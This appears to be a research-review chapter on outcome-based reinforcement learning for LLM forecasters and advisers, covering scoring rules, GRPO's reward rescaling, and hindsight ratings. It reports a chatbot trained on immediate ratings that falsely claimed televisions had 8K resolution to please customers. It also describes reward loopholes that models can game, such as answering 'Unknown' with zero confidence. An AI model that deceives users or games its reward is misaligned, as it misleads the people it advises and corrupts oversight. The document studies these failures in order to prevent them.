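Developers who distrust both human and AI judges can reward a model according to what happened. Since 2025, several teams have trained language models this way on thousands of resolved forecasting questions, and the trained models have usually forecast better than the originals. This improvement is to be expected mathematically, because luck averages out over thousands of separate events. The implications for advice are less clear, because advice provides far fewer outcomes to learn from.

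### Learning from coin flips

Levy (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained copies of a small model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 to isolate the effect of noise. Levy rewarded an ordinary copy for correct answers. For a noisy copy, Levy replaced each answer with a random label of 100 or 0, using the answer as the percentage chance of getting 100. A problem whose answer was 70 therefore had a 70% chance of being labelled 100 and a 30% chance of being labelled 0. Levy rewarded a format-only copy just for laying out its answer correctly.

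Levy ran the experiment twice with different coin tosses. In one run, the noisy copy's results were closer to the ordinary copy's, and in the other they were closer to those of the format-only copy, whose reward carried no information about mathematics. This suggests that luck in the training data can greatly affect how much a model learns, though two runs of a small model can't show how often learning fails.

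Levy's remedy is to replace the outcome with a price from Polymarket, a betting website where the price of a bet works as a probability. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 512 Polymarket questions, came closer to the market's prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But a model trained this way learns to imitate the market, and it can only be trained on questions that have a market price.

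### The first full demonstration

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on the real outcomes of 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. In later runs, they added about 100,000 AI-generated questions. For each market question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and showed the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score. The model saw the questions in date order, and only once each because repeated passes led to severe overfitting.

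The team took several precautions against leaked answers. Every test forecast was dated after the last training question resolved. They also dropped test questions whose deadlines had not yet passed when they built the dataset, because if a question about whether something will happen by December has already resolved in June, the answer is probably yes. They used another model, OpenAI's o3, to look for headlines that contained later news, and removed the affected questions. This left 1,265 test questions.

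| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model's Brier score has a 95% interval of 0.178 to 0.203. Its improvement over the original model is very unlikely to be luck (p < 0.001), while its lead over o1 is less certain (p < 0.05). Averaging seven forecasts probably helped a little, but a version trained only on the 10,000 market questions scored 0.199 without averaging. The market was far more accurate than any of the models.

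Turtel and colleagues also simulated betting one share on every test question, on whichever side the market had underpriced relative to the model's forecast. The trained model made $52 on a total stake of $433, a 12% return, and o1 made $39. The paper gives no interval for these totals. By a rough estimate, someone betting without skill would lose about $13 in fees on average, and the total would have a standard deviation of about $14 if the bets were independent. Luck alone would then be unlikely to explain a $52 profit. If the questions came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, as in an earlier example, the standard deviation would be about $27 and the evidence would be much weaker.

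The $13 lead over o1 could easily be luck. The original model also made a profit, so training can't explain all the winnings. Almost all the trained model's profit came from questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%. On those questions, its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied, with a 95% interval of 8.0 to 15.7. Where prices were close to 0% or 100%, the model did no better than chance.

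With longer training, some versions of the model drifted towards forecasts of 0% and 100%. One version trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0% or 100%. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, it described this as improbable in its reasoning and gave a probability of zero.

Removing the step of the algorithm that rescales rewards reduced the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%. Some answers then switched between English and Chinese or broke into gibberish, so the team added penalties for such text. With these penalties and the larger training set, the share was 13.1%. These shares don't measure overconfidence by themselves, because an extreme forecast can be correct. Still, the rescaling step made extreme forecasts five times as common with the same proper score as the reward.

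### Questions that an AI writes

Prediction markets offer a limited number of questions, and many concern sport or what a politician will say. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues got around this limit by having an AI write and resolve the 5,120 training questions. They trained Qwen3-32B with the log score and tested it on forecasts made from February 2025 onwards, after the last training forecast. They used a fixed training procedure and didn't pick the best checkpoint, so their results avoid the selection effect that makes erratic candidates look good.

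On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179, an improvement of 27%. The expected calibration error halved, from 0.218 to 0.104. On 500 new questions from the AI question writer, the Brier score improved by 19%, from 0.243 to 0.198. On both sets, the trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which is seven times its size. The paper shows its 95% intervals only as shaded bands on a graph.

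The 27% improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the original model's Brier score of 0.247 was barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Much of the gain may also come from better calibration. If the calibration gap were the same at every level of confidence, calibration would account for 0.218² − 0.104² = 0.037 of the improvement, or about half, using the earlier breakdown of the Brier score. By the same rough calculation, calibration accounts for only about a sixth of the 14-billion-parameter model's gain.

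The basic result has held up under other rewards. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues tried five scoring rules as the reward, and training with each one improved the Brier score and calibration on 965 test questions. The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did. Part of what they learned from outcomes may be that most of the events people ask about don't happen.

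*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes OpenForecaster, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on about 50,000 questions generated from the news. Most of them ask the model to name what will happen and say how confident it is, instead of giving a probability for a stated event. To prevent leaks, the model reads from a stored news archive, not the live web. A later paper on the same work, *Curating the Future*, reports that training on the raw questions made the model worse, and that it improved only after careful filtering.

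Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a larger experiment. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 generated questions, with the Brier score as the reward. It then tested the model on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025. On the scale used, always predicting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Always predicting the previous tournament's base rate of 18.8% would have earned 22.3. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison, though the post gives no uncertainty interval.

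Mantic's AI research agents had already gathered background material for each question. Without that material and some special forecasting tools, the model gained only about 3 points from training and never reached the untrained model's score with both. The training questions also ran until December 2025, well after the test tournament. They didn't include the test questions, but the model could still have learned how some events in the test period turned out. The two studies by Turtel and colleagues that separated training and test dates avoid this problem.

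### Learning from live questions

The safest protection against leaked answers is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this every day for eight days. At 8 p.m., the system gave each of three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas's high temperature would fall in a certain range. Each model searched the web at least once before giving a probability. The next evening, the system looked up the answers, computed the negative Brier score of each stored forecast and updated the models.

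Han and colleagues then tested all nine versions of each model, from before training to the eighth day, on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved as training went on. They plot these results with 95% intervals but don't list the numbers. The models could look up betting odds on the web, so some of the improvement may come from learning to find a market price and copy it.

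Even with a horizon of one day, the system couldn't find answers to an average of 36% of its questions at the scheduled time over five days of observation, and it discarded those questions. Han and colleagues regard this mainly as a waste of computation and training data, but it could also bias what the models learn. Suppose newspapers report a product launch the day it happens but publish nothing when a company quietly postpones one. If the system discards every question without a report, a model will learn that launches nearly always happen on time. The bias would be worse for an adviser trained on five-year plans if projects that succeed get reported sooner than projects that slowly fail.

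### Several forecasts for one outcome

When outcomes are scarce, developers can try to learn more from each one. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model forecast the same event on several dates and scored every forecast against the outcome.

Suppose that on 1 June a model gives a government a 20% chance of falling by the end of the month, then raises this to 50% on 15 June and 80% on 25 June. The government falls in June, so the Brier scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04. The first forecast scores badly but may still have been right, because perhaps only a fifth of governments in that position fall within a month. Because the Brier score is proper, the model still does best on average by stating the probability that the evidence supports on each date.

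Using this method, Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 training tasks, with a median horizon of eight days. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search a news archive, read articles, run calculations and report probabilities. All the training events came after the model's release, and it could retrieve only articles dated on or before the day of the forecast. They tested it on 230 later events from the same collection, Forecast-Dojo, with a median horizon of six days.

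Many of these questions had more than two possible answers, so the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the answers and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Giving every answer equal probability would have scored 0.771. Training improved the model's score from 0.731 (95% interval 0.685 to 0.777) to 0.626 (0.574 to 0.677), about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The answer it rated most likely was right on 51% of questions, up from 42% before training. On FutureX, a separate set of 343 questions, the Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.528. The betting market was still better than the trained model, typically giving the actual outcome about one and a half times as much probability.

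To test whether the extra dates helped, Ye and colleagues trained another copy on the same 1,028 events with only one date each, and it scored 0.668. The advantage of using several dates was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event, at 0.072, and smallest in the last three days, at 0.017. This is encouraging for longer-range questions, but extra dates don't add independent outcomes. If a government falls against the odds, the same bad luck counts against every forecast about it.

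Ye and colleagues also divide a forecaster's error into two parts. Let q be the best probability that anyone could have given from all the news published by a certain date, h the best probability given the articles the model found, and p the probability it reported. For a yes-or-no question, the expected Brier score exceeds the best possible one by

average of (q − h)² + average of (h − p)².

The first part is the information gap, caused by missing evidence, and the second is the reporting gap, caused by misjudging the evidence in hand. For example, suppose the articles a model found support a probability of 50%, and an article it missed would have moved this to either 80% or 20%, both equally likely. The information gap is 0.3² = 0.09. If the model reports 60%, the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01, so its expected score is 0.10 worse than the best possible.

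Nobody can observe q or h directly, so Ye and colleagues compared the two skills by saving the articles that the original and trained models had found and asking several models to forecast from each set without doing their own searches. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles the original found | Articles the trained model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, original | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
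| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every model did slightly better, by 0.011 to 0.016, with the articles the trained model found, so training improved the searches. But the trained model beat the original by about 0.06 when both had the same articles, so roughly four-fifths of the total gain came from better probabilities and a fifth from better evidence. The trained model was also ahead by 0.035 when neither had any articles, which again suggests that training on outcomes gives a model better starting assumptions.

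Training a model on preselected articles may even discourage it from doing research. Ye and colleagues applied OpenForecaster's method to the same original model, then let it search for itself. The trained model searched, read or calculated 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 times for the untrained model.

Ye and colleagues also tested a version of the model that kept a notebook between dates. It did no better than the version without one (0.630 against 0.626). They suggest that this is because each forecast received its own immediate reward, so the model got no reward for writing a note that improved later forecasts. The same problem could affect much strategic work, where an adviser may spend months on preparation that helps only with later decisions.

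### Rating advice before and after its consequences

All these models produced probabilities, whereas Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise people on choosing products, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot can see the specifications of three televisions, and a customer who wants 8K resolution, for example, has to ask about them.

Liang and colleagues used a larger AI model to play the customers and compare pairs of conversations. In the standard version, the simulated customer rated the chatbot at the end of the conversation. In the hindsight version, the customer made a decision and learned whether the purchase met the requirement before rating the chatbot. They scored the true value of each decision as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and up to 1 for buying something suitable, with cheaper choices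 worth more.

With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their decisions fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and true value both rose, and the chatbot told the customer that no 8K television was available.

The team then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Right after the conversation, people rated them almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the one trained with hindsight. Once buyers learned what they had bought, the first chatbot's average rating was 2.65 and the second's was 3.71. The true value of the decisions averaged −0.16 with the first and 0.43 with the second, a difference of 0.59 (95% interval roughly 0.4 to 0.8). The regret rate, based on whether buyers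 wanted to return the product, was 64% with immediate ratings and 23% with hindsight.

This is good evidence for using outcomes. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and an adviser can earn a higher rating by making that guess too optimistic. In the hindsight version, the simulated result doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so flattering descriptions no longer raise its rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot's words don't affect the simulation's errors. Della Penna uses the same idea in separating advice from the label that grades it.

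Luck played almost no part in this experiment, though. Whether a television had 8K resolution was already settled when the chatbot gave its advice, so hindsight revealed whether the chatbot had told the truth. If the customers had asked which start-up to invest in, hindsight would mostly have revealed which start-up got lucky, and the ratings could have shown the same outcome bias as the ratings of the bypass operation.

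A simulator could reduce that problem by simulating the same investment a thousand times and rating the average result, which is impossible with a real investment. But the adviser would then learn the simulator's assumptions about rare disasters, even if they were wrong. The study also gave no further information to people who bought nothing, so their later ratings couldn't penalize a chatbot for discouraging them from buying a suitable product.

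### Whether the training encouraged risk

The forecasting studies use questions that suit outcome-based rewards unusually well, because there are thousands of them, most resolve within days or weeks, and anyone can look up the answers. Success under these conditions doesn't show that a model could learn from five strategic decisions a year. Most of the tests also used the same kinds of questions as the training. Xu and colleagues point out that OpenForecaster's developers didn't test it with real money or in tournaments against expert forecasters.

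A better score doesn't prove better reasoning either. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, warn that it is easier to earn a reward without reasoning well on forecasting questions than on most reinforcement learning tasks. For example, a model that gives a low probability to every dramatic event will often score well.

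None of these studies measured risk-taking directly. The closest measure is the share of extreme forecasts in the first demonstration by Turtel and colleagues, which varied with the details of the algorithm. The improvements in calibration are mildly reassuring, because a model that had learned to gamble on bold forecasts should have become more overconfident. But an adviser can state honest probabilities and still recommend reckless actions.

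The tasks also gave the models little opportunity to take risks. None offered a choice that usually turns out slightly better but occasionally ends in disaster. In the betting simulation, every bet was one share, so a model couldn't bet more on a hunch, and profit wasn't part of its training reward. A forecast on a yes-or-no question can't lose more than 1 Brier point, and the worst purchase in the shopping task lost 1 point.

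Developers could test this fairly cheaply. They could present a model with many versions of the earlier choice between safe advice and risky advice with a rare, ruinous loss, without stating the odds. They would train one group of copies on fifty outcomes each and another on several thousand each, then count how often each copy recommended the risky option. If outcome-based training works as the mathematics suggests, most of the copies trained on fifty outcomes should come to recommend the risky option, even though it is the worse advice.

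## Training experiments on the choice of scoring rule and learning algorithm

A model can become overconfident even when its reward is a proper scoring rule, because the learning algorithm may rescale the reward before the model learns from it. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, extreme forecasts were five times as common when GRPO included a rescaling step as when it left that step out. Later work explains why and compares what a model learns from different proper scoring rules.

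### How GRPO rescales the reward

Standard GRPO subtracts the mean reward of a group of rollouts from each rollout's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the mean is harmless. Ye and colleagues prove that with four rollouts it shrinks the average update by a quarter but does not change its direction.

The division is harmful because the standard deviation depends on whether the event happens. In the earlier example, the true chance of an event was 70% and four rollouts forecast 90%, 70%, 60% and 40%. Their log scores have a standard deviation of 0.29 if the event happens and 0.66 if it doesn't. The division therefore multiplies rewards by 3.4 if the event happens but by only 1.5 if it doesn't, which penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong too lightly.

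| Forecast in the rollout | Average over many events, mean subtracted | Average over many events, mean subtracted and divided |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.06 | +0.39 |
| 70% | +0.09 | +0.29 |
| 60% | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 40% | −0.09 | −0.73 |

Without the division, training favours the correct forecast. With it, training favours the 90% forecast, however many events the model sees.

The distortion also depends on the size of the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts, only the sign of the difference between their rewards remains after the division. Each question then becomes a contest that the forecast with the higher reward wins by the same amount, however large the gap. A 99% forecast beats an honest 70% forecast whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, and the size of its penalty when the event doesn't happen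 no longer matters.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards does harm when rewards are noisy and close together. It has little effect when rewards are free of noise, so developers training models on mathematics had little reason to notice the problem. The remedy is to leave the division out. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the division is what changes the objective, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits it.

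### The probability that training aims at instead

Ye and colleagues derive a formula for the distorted target. Let q_k be the true probability of outcome k given the evidence, and σ_k the standard deviation of the rewards across rollouts if k occurs. With the division, training pushes the model towards

[q_k ÷ (σ_k + ε)] ÷ [sum of q_j ÷ (σ_j + ε) over all outcomes j],

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For example, suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and the rewards have a spread of 0.1 if it happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. Ignoring ε, the two terms are 0.7/0.1 = 7 and 0.3/0.3 = 1, so the target is 7/8, or 87.5%.

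The spreads depend on the model's current forecasts, so the distortion can reinforce itself. If the forecasts cluster tightly around some value q, then under both the Brier score and the log score the spread is q/(1 − q) times as large when the event doesn't happen as when it does. The formula then multiplies the true odds by the model's current odds. If the true probability is 70%, training correctly pushes a model whose forecasts cluster around 50% towards 70%. Once the forecasts reach 70%, the target moves to 84%, and as they follow it, to 93% and then 97%. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) describes this as a positive feedback loop.

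The distortion does not always produce overconfidence. If the two spreads in the example were swapped, the target would be 44%. With three outcomes, the distortion can also change which one has the highest probability. For example, true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, with spreads of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, give targets of 38%, 46% and 15%. Ye and colleagues show that the division never flattens the forecast if more likely outcomes always have smaller spreads, and that it does not distort the forecast if all the spreads are equal.

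The formula is exact only for very large groups of rollouts that share the same evidence. When a model does its own research, each rollout may find different articles, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size.

### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the algorithm on synthetic data, where they knew every true probability. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, assigned each category a random probability of "yes", and drew the answers from it. A toy model picked a whole-number probability from 1% to 99% for each category and received the log score as its reward. Each category had about 500 outcomes, enough to keep its share of "yes" answers close to the true probability.

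Standard GRPO trained the model to predict 99% for every category with a true chance above 50%, and 1% for every category below that. Its expected calibration error was 0.239. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the error was 0.002. PPO and RLOO, two other policy gradient methods that don't use this division, had errors of 0.005 and 0.002.

All four versions were 75% accurate, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. A developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem.

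Discrimination got worse as well as calibration. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a random event that happened than to a random event that didn't. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.75 because a model that assigns 99% to both a 55% event and a 95% event doesn't distinguish them. Relabelling all the 99% forecasts as 75% would repair the calibration but wouldn't restore that distinction.

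The second experiment used real outcomes from biology. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, predicted whether dampening a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in a cell. The test used genes that were not in the training data.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, invented data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
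| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

The gene experiment somewhat exaggerates the practical danger. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the other algorithms at their best checkpoint. They evaluated standard GRPO at the same late stage to see the effect of continued training, although its score on validation questions had started to fall much earlier. A developer who stopped training when the score started to fall would have had a less overconfident model.

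Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison on news events with their forecasting agent, GLM-4.5-Air. They trained it with the Brier score and with the log score, each with and without the division. The untrained model scored 0.731 on their 0-to-2 scale.

| Reward | Brier score with the division | Brier score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Training with the division left the model worse than it was before. Part of the gap in the first row comes from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. Out of 3,188, 121 were unusable with the division and 3 without. In the second row the counts were 10 and 13, so nearly all of that gap reflects worse probabilities. The model's top answer was right about equally often either way, and the division mostly hurt calibration.

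When developers compute the log score, they often treat any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% to avoid rewards of minus infinity. Ye and colleagues prove that this makes the scoring rule improper. A model that believes an event has a 0.05% chance now does slightly better by saying 0%, because the penalty is the same if the event happens and the score is slightly higher if it doesn't. The gain is tiny, but it encourages the model to report no risk of rare disasters, which an adviser should not ignore.

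### Five proper rules compared

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues left the division out and varied only the scoring rule. They trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, with horizons of 7 to 90 days, and tested it on 965 others.

Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast. The other two rules belong to the beta family, which gives extra weight to a chosen range of probabilities. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%.

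| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

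Whether a model was trained mattered much more than which scoring rule was used. Training with the Brier score improved the Brier score by 0.021 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.031), while the Brier-trained and log-trained models differed by only 0.0005. The weakest rule, Beta(8,8), still gave an improvement of 0.013 (interval 0.001 to 0.026).

Each row comes from one training run, so luck in training could explain the small differences between rules. Turtel and colleagues checked this for two of the rules by repeating the training with three random seeds each. The average Brier score was 0.1651 for the log-trained models and 0.1662 for the Brier-trained ones, which reverses the order in the table. Both had an average AUC of 0.7395. The log-trained models were still better calibrated on average, with an error of 0.043 against 0.066, though their worst run (0.063) was slightly worse than the best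 Brier-trained run (0.059).

Differences in output length also complicate the comparison. The model trained with Beta(8,8) wrote about seven times as much as the one trained with the spherical score, so it used more computation. Turtel and colleagues also used the same training settings for every rule, and a rule that did badly might have done better with settings tuned for it.

The evidence is inconclusive on whether training with a scoring rule that emphasizes unlikely events improves forecasts of them. Turtel and colleagues trained a model on Beta(2,8), a rule of this kind, and then used the same rule to score every model. The Beta-trained model came third in the main comparison, behind the log-trained and Brier-trained models, but first when they used one forecast per question instead of five.

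The rules differed most clearly in the kinds of error they reduced. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split each improvement into parts due to bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is the variation in the forecasts that tracks what will happen, and noise is the rest. The table gives each part as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score, with positive figures for improvements.

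| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Under every rule, more than half of the estimated improvement came from less bias. This fits the earlier suggestion that the models partly learned to give dramatic events lower probabilities, since only 28.5% of the test events happened. Doing so helps on questions like these, but it doesn't require a better understanding of any particular event.

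Across the repeated seeds, Brier training gave the models more information, while log training left them with less noise and less bias. A developer can reduce noise by running a model several times and combining the forecasts, so the Brier score may suit a system that does this. The log score may be better for someone who acts on a single forecast.

### Rewards for answers that the model chooses

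On an open-ended question, such as who will become Ukraine's next prime minister, a model names an answer and states its confidence that the answer is right. If a proper scoring rule is applied to the confidence alone, the model can get a perfect score by answering "Unknown" and giving this a 0% chance of being right. Yes-or-no questions don't have this loophole, because the question fixes the event that the model must give a probability for.

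Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) close the loophole in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by adding one point for a correct answer to the negative Brier score. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This is never below 0, the reward for answering "Unknown", and it rises with p, so the model does best by giving its best answer and its true confidence.

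The same approach fails with the log score, whose penalties have no limit. The next table compares expected rewards for a model that states its confidence honestly. In the last column, a correct answer earns two points instead of one.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier alone | One point plus log | One point plus Brier | Two points plus Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% ("Unknown") | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
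| 5% | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.0525 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the remaining text often lacked the facts needed to answer. A model rewarded only for correctness was right 63.0% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term to the reward cut that error to 0.03, with an accuracy of 62.1%. On mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

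A separate model trained afterwards to estimate the first model's confidence did almost as well on the original questions, with an error of 0.07. The advantage of the combined reward was that it also improved calibration on unfamiliar kinds of question, although the model was still far from calibrated there. Its error on those questions was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model rewarded only for correctness and 0.40 for the untrained model.

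*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* tested such rewards on real forecasting questions. It reports that accuracy plus the Brier score beat the Brier score alone, but its "Brier score" already includes one point for a correct answer and is equivalent to the reward used by Damani and colleagues. The comparison was therefore between one point for correctness and two. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples when trained with one point, and in about 4% when trained with two. The second point also improved accuracy without worsening the Brier score. A model rewarded for accuracy alone was so overconfident that it would have scored better by always stating 0% confidence.

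In theory, one point is enough. But for a guess with a 5% chance of being correct, one point makes the expected reward only 0.0025 higher than for "Unknown", while two points make it 0.0525 higher. Training uses a limited number of noisy rewards, so the model can easily fail to learn from a difference as small as 0.0025.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards have the loophole. If a correct answer earns one point, the loophole appears when the Brier term has a weight above 1. With a weight of 2, a guess with a 25% chance of being correct would have an expected reward of 0.25 − 2 × 0.1875 = −0.125, so answering "Unknown" would be better. Damani and colleagues had not found models exploiting such rewards in practice, but Tan and colleagues did, on some of the questions in realistic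 datasets. They also designed proper rewards that penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models tended to err in the direction penalized less.

The loophole matters for strategic advice because an adviser who recommends a plan and states its chance of success also chooses what to forecast. Rewarding only the accuracy of that probability would favour plans that are certain to fail, as with the adviser who steered the company from Spain to Norway.

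### Overconfidence that a better algorithm cannot remove

Developers can remove the overconfidence described so far by leaving out GRPO's division and including a proper score in the reward. They can check the result on invented questions with known probabilities and plenty of outcomes, as Bereket and Leskovec did. If a model is overconfident there, the reward or the algorithm is the cause. When the model outputs probabilities without writing out its reasoning, developers can also avoid sampling rollouts by training directly on a proper score. *Narrow Decision Models* notes that this has the same optimum as a policy gradient, without the extra noise.

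A proper reward and an undistorted algorithm don't help when outcomes are scarce. Suppose a model learns about a type of event with a true chance of 70% from only five resolved cases. The forecast with the best average score on those cases is the share in which the event happened. There is a 17% chance that it happened in all five, and then even a proper reward and an undistorted algorithm would push the model toward a forecast of 100%. The observed share is typically off by about 20 percentage points with five cases, but within about 2 points with 500, the number in the invented data.

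A language model is less exposed to this than the toy model, because it starts with some knowledge and can learn from related questions. Developers can also make it more cautious. If the model assumed at the start that every rate was equally likely, then after five successes in five cases Bayes' rule would give a forecast of 6/7, or 86%. Such forecasts are calibrated on average if the starting assumption is right, but five cases are still too few to check that assumption or to tell a 70% event from a 95% one.

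The problem is most serious for rare disasters. As calculated earlier, an adviser whose advice carries a 1% risk of disaster has a 61% chance of getting through fifty decisions without one. If no disaster occurs, a forecast of 0% gets the best score under every strictly proper rule. Evidence of the risk then has to come from outside the record, such as from similar decisions elsewhere or an examination of the reasoning behind the advice.

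## Training experiments that reward the reasoning

Even when a record contains no disasters, developers can examine the reasoning behind the advice and reward the model for reasoning well. They can give this process-based reward immediately, and luck in the outcome can't affect it. But somebody has to decide what counts as good reasoning, and a mistake in that decision won't average out as luck does.

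### From algebra to forecasts

Researchers first tried rewarding reasoning steps in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained models on school problems with feedback on either the final answer or each step. Both methods produced similar numbers of correct answers, but models trained only on final answers more often reached correct answers through faulty steps. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark individual steps in solutions to harder problems. A model trained on those marks was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers.

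Few steps in a forecast can be checked like a line of algebra, which either follows from the previous line or doesn't. For example, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, by Chai and colleagues, reproduces an AI agent's attempt to forecast whether Campbell's, the soup company, would report adjusted quarterly earnings above $0.39 per share. The agent found that analysts expected $0.39 or $0.40 and had been lowering their estimates. But it also recalled that companies beat analysts' expectations 60–70% of the time, and it calculated that the company's guidance implied about $0.42. It estimated a 34% chance that earnings would exceed $0.39.

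A judge can check the analysts' figures against the search results. But no rule determines how much weight each consideration deserves, so the judge can't show that 34% is right and 45% is wrong.

### An audit of flawed forecasts

Chai and colleagues audited 150 attempts by leading AI agents to answer 30 live questions on Polymarket. They looked for errors such as overstating the evidence or changing a probability without enough support, and verified by hand the errors they found. Attempts with a detected error predicted the correct outcome about as often as attempts without one. The team concludes that outcomes can't reveal errors in the process.

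That conclusion is too strong for an audit of this size. Suppose half of the 150 attempts contained an error and three-quarters of all attempts were right. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between attempts with and without an error would extend about 14 percentage points either way. A serious error, such as inflating a 70% forecast to 95%, would also leave accuracy unchanged.

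The finding is also a problem for process-based rewards. If flawed reasoning really leads to equally good forecasts, removing the flaws won't improve the forecasts. The case for rewarding the reasoning depends on there being errors that make forecasts worse on average but can't be detected from a single noisy outcome.

### Scoring the reasoning without the outcome

The team then trained DeepForecaster, a forecasting agent built on the 35-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6. The agent searches the web and keeps a notebook. Whenever it finishes a line of inquiry, it records there its current probabilities, the evidence, what it has searched for and what information is still missing. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues from only the question and the notebook. These updates divide each attempt into segments.

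A separate model, GLM-5.2, judges each segment with a rubric that has five dimensions.

| Dimension | What earns high marks |
|---|---|
| Search | Looking for information that could change the forecast, and stopping when the results become repetitive |
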